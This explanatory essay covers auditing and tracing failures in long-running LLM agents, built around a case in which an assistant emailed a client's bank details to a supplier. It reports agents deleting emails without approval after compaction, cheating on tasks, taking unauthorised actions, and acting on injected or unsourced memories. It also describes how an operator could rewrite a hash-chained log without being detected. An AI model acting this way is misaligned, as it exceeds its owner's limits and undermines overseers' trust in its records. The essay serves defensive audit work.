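Twelve good fields on every tool call would still miss part of what happened to the bookkeeper's data. If Tuesday's summary saved a client's bank details to memory and Thursday's run loaded them into a prompt, both transfers took place between tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites the replay study and proposes that the harness record each transfer of content between stores. The paper distinguishes four stores (the prompt, the session history, the lasting memory and the outside environment) and identifies eight kinds of transfer between them.

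| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Mail, web pages or tool results enter the prompt | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, a fingerprint of each piece, the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions, tool descriptions and memories | Fingerprints of what it loaded, which memories it admitted, which written rules have a control behind them |
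| Compaction | A summary replaces older turns | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | The assistant saves something for later sessions | Source pieces and their labels, who wrote the entry, the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges stored memories | Source entries, how much authority the source had, which entries it replaced or revoked |
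| Action | A tool changes something outside | Tool and arguments, where the inputs came from, the approval and how often the agent has used it, the time |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored snapshots and of the model server's cache, effects it could not undo |
| Delegation | A sub-agent receives a task | The task, its sources and labels, the permissions passed on, the result returned |

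Shah and Kathrotia sort transfer failures into three kinds. A transfer can let in unchecked content, such as an injected instruction. It can lose information in rewriting, as when compaction drops a user's constraint. Or it can restore an earlier state only in part, so that the files are back to normal while the model server still holds text from the abandoned attempt.

All eight records use the same format, listing the identifiers and labels of inputs and outputs, so an auditor can trace content back from record to record. For Thursday's email, she would start at the action record and find the sub-agent's task among its inputs. From the delegation record, she would then find the main assistant's prompt. If the context assembly record for that prompt listed a memory entry from Tuesday, the memory-write record would show which client's mail the entry came from. If it listed two invoices and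 no such entry, the cause would be in Thursday's run.

The record of an action also includes how many times the agent has used an approval. Without this count, an agent that retries a job or resumes after a crash can carry out the same approved action twice. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep approvals and their counts outside the prompt, because compaction and rollback can alter the prompt.

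Ordinary code can do most of the checking. It can compare fingerprints, confirm that a sub-agent received no more permissions than its parent had, or check whether an account number is still there after compaction. But if the owner wrote "never send bank details by email" and compaction reduced it to "be careful with client data", only a model or a person can judge whether the summary keeps the instruction's meaning. A model making this judgement may read untrusted text, so an attacker can target it too. Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the owner's constraints before any untrusted content enters the prompt.

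They built the record-writers in Python and tested them on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless. The other half each contained a planted fault, with 20 runs for each of six kinds:

- an injected instruction with a forged source
- a user constraint lost in compaction
- a merged memory that had lost the limits on its use
- an approval used again after a rollback
- old text left on the model server after a rollback
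- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on tainted content

A log of tool calls alone was enough to detect 20 of the 120 faults, with no false alarms. Standard traces in the OpenTelemetry format, which many developers already use, were enough to detect 28 but also produced false alarms on 42 harmless runs. Full transfer records made it possible to detect 118 faults and identify the exact step where each began, again with no false alarms. Without the model-based checks, the number detected fell to 110 because the summaries had lost some constraints in paraphrasing.

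They also removed groups of fields to see which mattered. They located the faulty step in only 48.3% of cases without the links between inputs and outputs, 65% without the approval and cache identifiers, and 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after rewriting. So the links that would connect Thursday's email with Tuesday's memory entry mattered most of the groups they removed.

Shah and Kathrotia planted failures of the kinds their records are meant to expose, which makes the high scores less surprising. The test shows that the fields expose such failures when they occur, but not how often they occur in ordinary use or how many other kinds there are. Shah and Kathrotia say that live workloads still need testing. The overhead is easier to judge. Seven of the eight record-writers typically added between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds, and the one for compaction added 81.6. The records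 of a thousand transfers take up about half a megabyte, not counting the stored transcripts or screenshots.

The design assumes that the agent cannot alter the records. It does not protect against a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the store, as the bookkeeper can.

### Detecting changes to the log

A hash chain is the usual way to make changes visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice any change to the text produces a different one. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, give the rule for the chain as

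eᵢ.prev = H(eᵢ₋₁)

That is, the entry numbered *i* contains the fingerprint of the whole entry before it, including the fingerprint stored there.

Suppose the log has 400 entries on Thursday evening and the email is entry 373. If someone changes the recipient in entry 373, its fingerprint no longer matches the one recorded in entry 374. They can update entry 374 to match, but that changes its own fingerprint, so they must also update entry 375, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will therefore detect an edit that wasn't carried through to entry 400.

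The chain of fingerprints does not reveal a change if someone recomputes every fingerprint after it, which needs no secret and takes a computer a fraction of a second. Anyone who can write to the file can delete entry 373 from a 400-entry log, recompute the 27 entries after it, and leave a log of 399 entries in which every fingerprint matches. Deleting everything from entry 373 onwards is even easier, because the remaining 372 entries still form a valid chain without any recomputing.

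Bindschaedler and colleagues measured some of these gaps. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. With a bare hash chain, they detected the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, which has no successor to expose a mismatch. They also created ten forks, in which two versions of a log share a beginning and then diverge. Checking either version alone did not reveal the fork, because each was internally consistent. They detected all ten once they could compare the logs with fingerprints stored outside the system.

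The party who stores such fingerprints is a witness. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan, explains that a witness needs only the number of records and the fingerprint of the latest one. If the bookkeeper's witness wrote down 400 and the fingerprint of entry 400 on Thursday evening, the auditor can recompute that fingerprint from the log she receives on Friday. If someone has removed entry 373 and resealed the log, the result won't match the witness's copy. If someone has cut off the end and no entries have been added since, there will be no entry 400.

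The witness has to be someone the operator doesn't control. Help Net Security notes that a witness you run yourself proves nothing to your customer. The bookkeeper could have the harness send the two numbers to her lawyer every evening, which would cost almost nothing. But a witness protects only the entries that were in the log at the last report. If she rewrote Thursday's entries that afternoon, the lawyer would receive a fingerprint of the false version that evening.

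More frequent reports narrow that window. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a fingerprint on a public blockchain after every batch of events. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, at most about 100 seconds of entries are exposed. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper chains. They think this is worthwhile mainly when two organisations are in dispute and have not agreed in advance on a neutral party. If the organisations have agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service may be simpler. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

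Signatures alone don't stop an operator from altering the log, although they rank highest on Nian and colleagues' integrity scale. An operator who holds the signing key can shorten the log and sign it again. Signing an old log also doesn't show that it was intact before it was signed.

A witness can vouch only for events that reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system, which guarantees only the integrity of the events it receives. If the sub-agent could run arbitrary commands and sent the email through some program other than the logged mail tool, the log could omit the email despite having a perfect chain and a reliable witness. The harness therefore has to block any route that bypasses the log.

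### Evidence from existing software

Nian and colleagues relied on a scan of six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, to argue that current agent software falls short of these requirements. The scan used *Agent Audit* (2026), a tool that checks an agent's code and configuration for security flaws before deployment. Despite its name, it does not examine audit records. It produced 617 findings and classed 269 of them as critical. Of all the findings, 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it.

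The 617 findings therefore measure security. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that security and auditability are connected because a system with unvalidated inputs can't produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, since an attacker who can run commands on the machine may be able to alter the log. But a project could fix all 617 problems and still record no approvals. The count may also overstate the number of real problems. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, it produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 of them as probable false positives.

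*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) offers better evidence that fuller records are feasible. It presents a firewall that sits between the model's tool calls and the code that carries them out. The firewall checks each call's arguments against the configured policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Nian and colleagues report that, over 1,000 calls, the firewall added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the user would not notice the delay.

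In the same evaluation, the firewall blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The attacks were curated, so the result doesn't show how the firewall would perform against an attacker who has studied it. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, blocking them all would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. Both *AEGIS* and *Agent Audit* come from the group behind *Auditable Agents*, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

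The overhead figure covers only what the firewall records, which includes the tool, its full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. If the owner had approved emails through the firewall, this record would have let the auditor reach a verdict on the approval rule in the bookkeeper's table. The record also names the component that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call. For Thursday's email, the auditor would have the sub-agent's name but would still need other records to find out who gave it the task.

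## What the assistants' own logs keep and lose

The bookkeeper has no such firewall, so she has to rely on whatever OpenClaw recorded under its default settings. The audit ledger is the easiest place to start because it lists the runs and tool calls of all her agents together.

### What the ledger records

According to OpenClaw, the Gateway can record eight kinds of event. By default it records the start and end of each agent run and each tool call. The other four, which the owner has to turn on, record that the assistant has processed an incoming message, queued an outgoing one, begun to send it, and finished sending it. The owner also has to turn on execution identity, a separate record of who or what started each run.

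An entry gives the time, a sequence number, the agent, the tool's name and a status such as succeeded, failed, timed out or blocked. Thursday's email would probably appear as two entries at about 10:40, one for when the mail tool started and one for when it succeeded, both in the sub-agent's session. The ledger never includes prompts, message bodies, tool arguments, tool results, attachments, filenames, web addresses or the text of error messages. Both entries would therefore look just as they do now if the sub-agent had sent the right details to the right client.

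The developers left content out of the logs to avoid copying conversations into a second store, but the logs can still reveal who the assistant was talking to. Run and tool entries usually include a session key, which may contain that person's account name.

OpenClaw's stated reason for having run and tool records on by default is that an owner who turns on logging after something has gone wrong can't use it to find out what happened. The same argument applies to the records that are off by default. If the bookkeeper enables them on Friday, the change takes effect without the restart that older versions required, but the new records won't cover Thursday.

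Message records might not have helped her much anyway, because they don't contain the recipient's address. The Gateway replaces each address with a pseudonym calculated from a secret key, so an owner can see that two messages went to the same place but not where. OpenClaw points out that this doesn't make recipients anonymous, because anyone who can read the database also has the key and can test a guessed address. With some technical help, the bookkeeper could compute the pseudonym for the supplier's address and look for a match. Her auditor couldn't do this from an exported copy, because exports leave out the key.

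The Gateway also records an outgoing message only if it passes through the shared delivery code. If the sub-agent's mail tool is a plugin that sends email another way, the Gateway will not create a message entry, even with every setting on.

### Why a missing entry proves nothing

The Gateway keeps at most 100,000 entries and doesn't return any older than 30 days. A run with ten tool calls produces 22 entries, so an assistant could make about 150 such runs a day for 30 days before reaching the 100,000-entry limit. The bookkeeper's assistant is unlikely to be that busy, but she would still have found nothing in the ledger about that Thursday if the supplier had complained six weeks later.

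Recent entries can be missing too. The Gateway puts each entry in a queue, and a background process writes it to the database while the run continues. If the queue fills up, the disk fails or the program crashes, the entry may be lost. A failed write doesn't stop the run. The developers could have made the assistant wait until each entry was stored, but then a fault in the ledger would stop all its work. They call the ledger "best-effort" and recommend an outside system to anyone who needs a complete archive.

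They warn, "Absence of a row proves nothing." This matters most for an owner who wants to show that her assistant behaved well. Suppose she forbids it to send email between 22:00 and 06:00. A mail-tool entry at 02:14 is evidence that the assistant broke the rule, but a month without such entries doesn't show that it complied, because an entry may never have reached the database.

Approvals are recorded more reliably. When someone approves or refuses an action through OpenClaw, the Gateway saves the decision without using that queue and keeps it for 30 days. However, it can link the decision to a particular execution only if it also has an identity record for that execution. Without one, it reports the link as missing rather than inferring it. An owner who approves emails but leaves identity records off may therefore be unable to connect a saved approval to a disputed email.

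### Unknown, ambiguous and unattributed

Of OpenClaw's features, execution identity comes closest to showing what started a run. If it is on, the owner can query the Gateway to find out which person or system started a run, how the request arrived, what the parent run was, if any, and what decisions were recorded. Where evidence is missing, the Gateway reports the kind of gap.

It returns "unknown" when it has no record of the run or can't read the record. A single field can also be unknown, for example when the Gateway has evidence that a user logged in but can't match the login to a profile.

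"Ambiguous" means one run identifier covers several executions, which can happen when the Gateway recovers a job after a restart. The Gateway lists up to 50 candidates for the owner to choose from. It never selects the latest automatically, because that might attach the wrong evidence to the run.

A run is "unattributed" if the Gateway has a record of it but cannot link it to an identifiable person or account. This happens when someone types a command directly on the machine or when a client connects with a shared password.

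When a webhook starts a run, OpenClaw also usually records a source but no person. Suppose the bookkeeper's invoicing service starts a run by sending a web request to the Gateway. The Gateway matches the request to a rule she set up and records the rule's identifier, so she can tell that the request came through the invoice hook. But everyone who uses the hook authenticates with the same secret, so the request could have come from the invoicing service, a former employee who kept the secret, or someone who stole it.

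For a chat message, the messaging platform's plugin identifies the sender, and the Gateway stores that person under a pseudonym. OpenClaw does not independently check the sender's identity with Telegram or any other service, so this evidence is only as reliable as the plugin. If the Gateway combines messages from two people into one run, it records the sender as unknown.

A run may not have been authorised even if the person who started it is known. OpenClaw uses "attribution-only" when the Gateway recorded who started something but did not use that information to decide whether to allow it. It uses "enforced" only when a check controlled the outcome.

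### Reconstructing Thursday's email

With the default settings, the bookkeeper would begin with the two ledger entries at 10:40. She would use the run identifier and session recorded there to find the sub-agent's transcript, which shows the recipient, the text of the email and the task description that the sub-agent received. If that description already contained the client's bank details, the mistake happened earlier, so she would check the main assistant's transcript next. She may find that one run read two invoices, or that the details appeared in a summary of older messages.

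She should copy the transcripts soon. OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* gives a default age limit of 30 days for stale sessions and a cap of 5,000 unarchived ones. Archives of reset or deleted sessions have no age limit by default. OpenClaw also masks transcript text that matches patterns for secrets, and owners can add their own patterns. If she had added one for account numbers to protect her clients, she might no longer be able to tell whose account number was in the email.

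Job history can show that Thursday's 07:00 summary finished hours before the email, so the job probably didn't trigger it directly. But Tuesday's summary could still have saved the details to memory, and she would have to open the memory file to check. If the details are there, she has a possible source, and she could find out when they were saved by searching Tuesday's transcripts for the tool call that wrote them.

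| Source | What started it? | What had it read? | Which instruction allowed it? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger, default settings | The run and session, but not who was behind them | No | No | Names the agent and the tool |
| Ledger with identity records | The route, often the parent run, sometimes a person | No | Any approval linked to the execution | At most a pseudonym for the person who started it |
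| Transcripts | The message or task that led to the run | Mail, tool results and summaries in the session | Instructions in the chat and the sub-agent's task | Shows where the wrong details first appeared |
| Job history | Whether a scheduled job ran at the time | No | Which job ran, if one did | No |
| Memory and instruction files | No | What the harness may have loaded, as the files stand now | Standing orders as they stand now | No |

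The bookkeeper can answer the first two questions reasonably well if the transcripts are intact. The third is harder because she can find every instruction in the transcript, but she can't tell from an instruction's presence alone whether the model acted on it.

None of these sources can establish who is responsible, and they omit some details that might help. If a plugin's check allowed the email, the Gateway's receipt records that a plugin made the decision, but not which one. OpenClaw can also hand work to an outside agent program. If that program doesn't report its actions back, the Gateway marks them as "unsupported", and the owner has to look for the program's own logs.

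### When the assistant reports that it has finished

After the supplier's call, the bookkeeper may tell the assistant to request that the email be deleted. If the assistant replies "Done", the model generated that text, and it can be wrong about what happened. Shah and Kathrotia want harness code to write every audit record because the model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong.

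The harness records need careful reading too, because "success" has several meanings in them. For messages it tracks, OpenClaw distinguishes between those the delivery queue has accepted, those the platform has begun to send, and those for which the platform has returned proof of delivery. If the Gateway crashes during sending and can't establish the outcome, it records "unknown". A tool call marked as succeeded reported no error, but it may still have sent a message to the wrong recipient.

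If a paired device reports that it carried out an action, OpenClaw's Gateway records the result as attribution-only. If a plugin finishes without calling the code that would have carried out the action, the Gateway records the result as "unknown". According to OpenClaw, it never treats success alone as proof that an action was authorised.

An accurate report that a task was completed can also leave out harm done along the way. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in shared workspaces where agents often delivered correct work but also took an unauthorised action. An owner who checks only whether the job was done would miss the unauthorised action.

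### A company-hosted record

GitLab, which hosts software projects, has taken a different approach with its AI Governance Dashboard, now in beta for paying customers. GitLab describes it as a way to find out who ran an agent, what the agent did and who is accountable. The dashboard covers coding agents, not assistants that answer mail, but the bookkeeper has a similar problem.

For a session run by GitLab's own agents, the dashboard shows the prompt the developer sent, the model that ran, the tools and outside tool servers the agent used, and the project it changed. The prompt is the main addition over OpenClaw's ledger, whose users have to find the matching transcript to see what someone asked for. GitLab's list does not include tool arguments or results, so an investigator may still need more than the dashboard to reconstruct an email word for word.

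GitLab, which sells the product, says customers can also download an "immutable" copy of a session or send the events continuously to a separate security system. Such a copy could be useful in a dispute because the developer whose agent caused the problem would not be the only person holding the record. The bookkeeper has no such separation because she owns the machine that stores OpenClaw's database.

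The dashboard covers agents from other companies, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, only after someone sets up capture on the developer's machine. For Cursor and Codex, a background job then sends the sessions every 30 minutes. Until the job runs, the most recent part of a session may exist only on that machine, where the developer may be able to change it.

An OpenClaw owner can build something similar with OpenTelemetry. Export to an outside system is off by default, and so is the separate option to capture messages and tool content. Even with both on, the export leaves out the hidden reasoning text held by the model's provider. Its queues are also limited in size, so it doesn't guarantee a complete record.

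### Instructions that disappear from the prompt

An instruction can be safe in the transcript and still be missing from the prompt that the assistant works from. This can happen after compaction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes the process as follows. Let z̄ be everything in the agent's context after its latest action, B the size limit, and C the program that writes the summary. The context for the next step is then

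z = z̄ if |z̄| ≤ B, and z = C(z̄; B) otherwise.

The next step and the next summary both start from z. If C leaves out an instruction such as "show me every draft before you send it", that instruction is lost unless someone repeats it or the harness loads it from elsewhere.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what can happen after a session is compacted. The study was prompted by a February 2026 incident in which Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw assistant had deleted emails although she had told it to confirm first. The test agent had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness compacted it and a scripted message told the agent to continue.

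The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost it (37%). Losing the instruction clearly made unapproved deletions more likely, but when the researchers repeated it straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

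Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions of this kind into long chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks, and checked whether they survived. On average, the methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions. The tests mostly used open models, and two of the methods, which kept almost nothing, did not use a language model to write the summary. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer sessions, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the type of session. Retention also depended on length, reaching about 90% on tool-use sessions of only 10,000 tokens.

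Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much smaller losses in real use. From 44 coding sessions between people and agents, they extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them according to one model judge and 75.5% according to another.

Much of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. Wang and colleagues looked only at instructions about how to do a task. In the coding sessions, the most common instructions described what to build, and summaries dropped just 6.2% of those, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Even so, about 64% of the instructions about how to work survived, far more than 17%. The sessions also differed. Wang and colleagues usually stated each instruction once, at the start of a very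 long text often assembled from many separate conversations on similar topics. Neither study followed an assistant that handles a firm's mail for months, so the bookkeeper can't assume that either figure applies to her assistant.

Repeated compaction adds to the loss. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51.

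In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so a missing rule isn't necessarily the cause of a violation. An auditor who finds that a summary dropped the owner's instruction should check whether the assistant was already ignoring it.

Prohibitions can also weaken without compaction. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports 4,416 trials with 12 models, in which compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Compliance with instructions to do something did not decay in the same way. The paper attributes this to the text that obeying such an instruction leaves in the conversation, which reinforces the instruction. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such text. It is also hard for an owner to see in the log that a prohibition was obeyed, because an email that the assistant rightly didn't send usually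 leaves no entry.

Wang and colleagues had some success keeping instructions separate from the summary. A small model read only the user's messages, listed any lasting instructions and added the list to the compacted session. This kept over 90% of the instructions, and compliance in multiple-choice tests rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

OpenClaw owners can do something similar by hand by putting a rule in the standing orders file, where it doesn't depend on a summary the way a rule in the chat does. But the file is still only text for the model to read. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

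### Memories that lose their source

An assistant with lasting memory may also keep a statement without recording who made it. Suppose a supplier writes, "You can send me client bank details for checking," and the assistant saves, "Client bank details may go to this supplier." That line could later look like the owner's permission.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories, with the same claim in both histories of a pair. In one, the user stated the claim. In the other, it came from a source with no authority to approve the later action, such as an outside report or a suggestion by the assistant. They then had seven models write memories from both histories under each of seven sets of instructions, for a total of 49 combinations. Most of the sets were adapted from existing memory systems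 such as Mem0 and Letta.

In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory implied more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided this only by saving none of the 350 unauthorised claims. On average, the failure occurred in 17.8% of cases. In another 74.0%, the model did not save the claim, and in 8.2% it saved the claim with its limits intact. So when the model saved a claim from an unauthorised source, it left out those limits about two-thirds of the time.

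Zhan and colleagues also tested what models do with such memories. When a claim had no source attached, the models took the action about as often when the source did not permit it (50.3% of cases) as when it did (49.4%). Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating how the claim could be used reduced them to 5.8%.

In a full test, another model assigned these labels automatically when the assistant saved a memory. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the assistant completed about as many legitimate tasks (139 without labels, 140 with them). The researchers chose the model that acted on the memories partly because it did well in earlier trials, so other assistants might do worse. The histories came from customer-service tasks in a benchmark, and the researchers did not test OpenClaw's own memory system.

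Without such labels, the bookkeeper would need the original conversation to find out that the supplier, not she, had written the permission. Shah and Kathrotia argue that a harness should keep the relevant part of a transcript as long as any memory based on it exists. OpenClaw's default age limit for stale sessions could break the link between memory and transcript after a month, while the line in the memory file has no age limit.

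Deleting the line may not be enough either. OpenClaw warns that a later conversation, a direct change to the file or another memory plugin can put the same information back. If the supplier's message is still in the mailbox and the assistant reads it again, the false permission could return with a new date.

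## Working out causes from long records

Even if her transcripts were intact and every memory entry named its source, the bookkeeper would still have to work out what caused the email. The records might show that on Tuesday a client emailed his new bank details, and the 07:00 summary saved them to memory. On Thursday at 10:31, the supplier asked which account to use for a refund. The harness loaded the memory entry into the prompt, the main assistant wrote the account number into a task for the sub-agent, and the sub-agent sent it at 10:40.

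This list has every event in order, but it doesn't mark any one of them as the cause. Without the memory entry, the email would not have contained a client's details. The email would not have been sent at all without all three of the supplier's question, the standing orders on payment questions and the sub-agent's permission to send. None of these four factors was enough alone. If she wants to prevent a repeat, the permission may matter most, but a lawyer might care more about the standing orders.

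Conversely, if the client's details were in both memory and an open attachment, the email might still have gone out if either one had been missing. In that case, neither was necessary, although the number must have come from one of them.

Errors also change form as they pass from one step to the next. Shah and Kathrotia point out that when a harness extracts memories from a summary, a careless paraphrase becomes a stored fact. They cite experiments in which errors spread more as the chain of agents grew longer, and in which blind retries repeated the same error. The step where the failure becomes visible may contain no mistake, as when a sub-agent follows its instructions and copies a wrong number it was given.

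Some causes don't appear in the transcript, such as text that stays on the model server after a rollback. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this leftover text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although it was no longer in the request. An auditor could therefore read the whole request without finding the cause. Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly where a session keeps its server state after an aborted step.

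### Finding the decisive step

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a bad outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let τ be the recorded run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′ be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected. The mistake is a decisive error if

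Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

so correcting it would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

In the bookkeeper's case, the earliest candidate for the decisive error is Tuesday's memory entry. But a step counts as the decisive error only if it was a mistake, and saving a client's new bank details may have been sensible. If so, the decisive error is Thursday's task for the sub-agent. This can't be settled from the log, because it depends on what the assistant should have been storing.

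*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) instead describes the decisive step as the one at which the failure becomes unrecoverable, which would arguably be when the email went out. Two auditors using different definitions could therefore agree on every event and still name different decisive steps.

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is counterfactual replay, which means running the episode again with one thing changed. For Thursday's email it would go like this:

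1. Define the failure so that anyone can check for it. Here, a message to the supplier contains another business's account number.
2. Restore everything as it was just before the suspected step, including the prompt, the memory files and the mailbox. Replace the mail tool with a dummy so that nothing goes out.
3. Run the episode, say, 20 times without changing anything, and count the failures.
4. Remove the memory entry and run it another 20 times.
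5. Compare the counts, put the entry back and move on to the next suspect.

Repetition is needed because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If the unchanged episode fails in 6 of 20 runs, a single run without the memory entry would succeed 70% of the time even if the entry had nothing to do with the failure. Six failures in 20 unchanged runs and none in 20 runs without the entry would be much better evidence. If the entry made no difference, all six failures would occur in the unchanged runs only about 1% of the time.

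Replay can mislead too. If the number was also in an attachment, removing only the memory entry might change nothing, so she would have to remove both. If the unchanged episode never fails again, she can't tell whether the failure was rare or step 2 missed something, such as text left on the model server.

Replay takes a lot of compute, so many researchers instead judge what a replay would show. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make this judgement. The method first finds the step where the failure became visible, then maps which later steps used information from which earlier ones. It traces that map backwards from the failure, and the model goes through the steps reached in time order, labelling each deviation as introduced, passed on, altered or corrected. A separate search finds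 loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate causes, and for each one the model judges whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure.

The definition does not specify what happens after the repair. Zhang and colleagues assume that later steps are also made correct, while Liao and colleagues let the run continue without further correction. If the main assistant had left the account number out of the task, the email would have been harmless under the first assumption. Under the second, the sub-agent might still have found the number in memory and sent it.

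Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, trace information with less computation. They note that related steps in a long log may be far apart, with other agents' work in between, and that the same content keeps recurring in slightly different words. Their program therefore starts from the final result and works backwards through handovers between agents and recurring details such as numbers and identifiers. It gives a model a brief overview of the whole run and a detailed record of each linked step, replacing repeated text with references and shortening overlong passages. It then prompts the model once to identify the decisive step. The bookkeeper could apply the first part of this method by searching all her transcripts for the account number and reading the matches from last to first. That would find the number wherever the assistant had copied it exactly, but would miss an instruction that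 had been reworded.

### How often these methods find the right step

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. The runs attempted questions from two existing test sets for AI assistants. A program had designed the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some of these logs run to 130 steps.

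Three experts on AI agents labelled each log with the agent responsible, the decisive step and an explanation. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of the labels, and they discussed those until they agreed. Nobody reran the episodes, so the labels reflect what the experts believed a correction would have changed.

The first results, from 2025, were poor. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using OpenAI's GPT-4o to find a mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The step-by-step method was best at finding the exact step, but succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. Reading the whole log at once was best at naming the agent that made the mistake, at 53.5%. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the mistaken steps.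 Shah and Kathrotia report a similar result from TRAIL, another early benchmark, where models with long input limits did poorly at locating errors that people had marked in agents' traces.

Scores have risen a good deal since then. In the table, "short" and "long" refer to the two parts of Who&When.

| Method | Source | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, long logs | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
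| Random choice | Zhang and colleagues | 19.1% | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the task's answer | Zhang and colleagues | 15.3% | 8.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o with error tracing | Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% | 74.1% |

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted newer models to find the steps and agents responsible for failures. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short logs, finding 52.4% of the steps. Claude Opus 4.8 found the most steps in long logs, at 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 found 35.7% of the steps in long logs but named the right agent in 82.1% of them.

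A newer model with a plain prompt therefore seems to do about as well as GPT-4o with an elaborate method. But Zheng and colleagues' long logs averaged 29 steps, while Luo and colleagues report an average of 51.6 for the full set. Zheng and colleagues' scores on long logs are also all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested on 28 logs rather than 58. If so, each log accounts for 3.6 percentage points of a score.

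Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. With two different models, it found the exact step more often than any of ten other methods, on both LongRCA and Who&When. The gain over the best competitor was small, between 1.84% and 3.26%, and on LongRCA the margin of error nearly includes no gain. The method had a clearer advantage in token use, with 66–90% fewer tokens than those competitors.

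In the best results on Who&When, a model picks the wrong step in about half of the short logs and about 60% of the long ones. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small model, found that many predictions on the long logs missed the labelled step by more than 30 steps. An owner who asks a model to read her logs can put some trust in the agent it names, but she should treat the step as a place to start reading.

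The cause of a failure is easier to find in logs from a single agent. *CoEvo-RSI* left these logs out of its tests on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". But according to *RecordRoute* (2026), researchers planted the failures in that benchmark, and planted failures may be easier to spot than ones that arise on their own. The bookkeeper's case involves two agents and a memory that lasts for days, so results from the harder tests are probably a better guide to it.

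Failures that produce no error message are also harder to trace. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that look for the source of faults in data. When the data had drifted without any check failing, the agents found nearly all the relevant evidence but couldn't confirm a single cause, and often used up their allowed steps. Thursday's email was a failure of this kind, because the mail tool reported success.

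Weaker models in the *DataTrace* tests usually traced the fault in the right direction but stopped about one step short of the cause. In the bookkeeper's case, such a model might identify the task description as the cause and miss the memory entry behind it. GPT-5-mini named no cause in 60% of cases, but when it did name one, it was exactly right 88% of the time. GPT-4o-mini always named a cause. An owner is better off with a model that sometimes gives no answer, because a confident wrong answer could lead her to fix the wrong thing.

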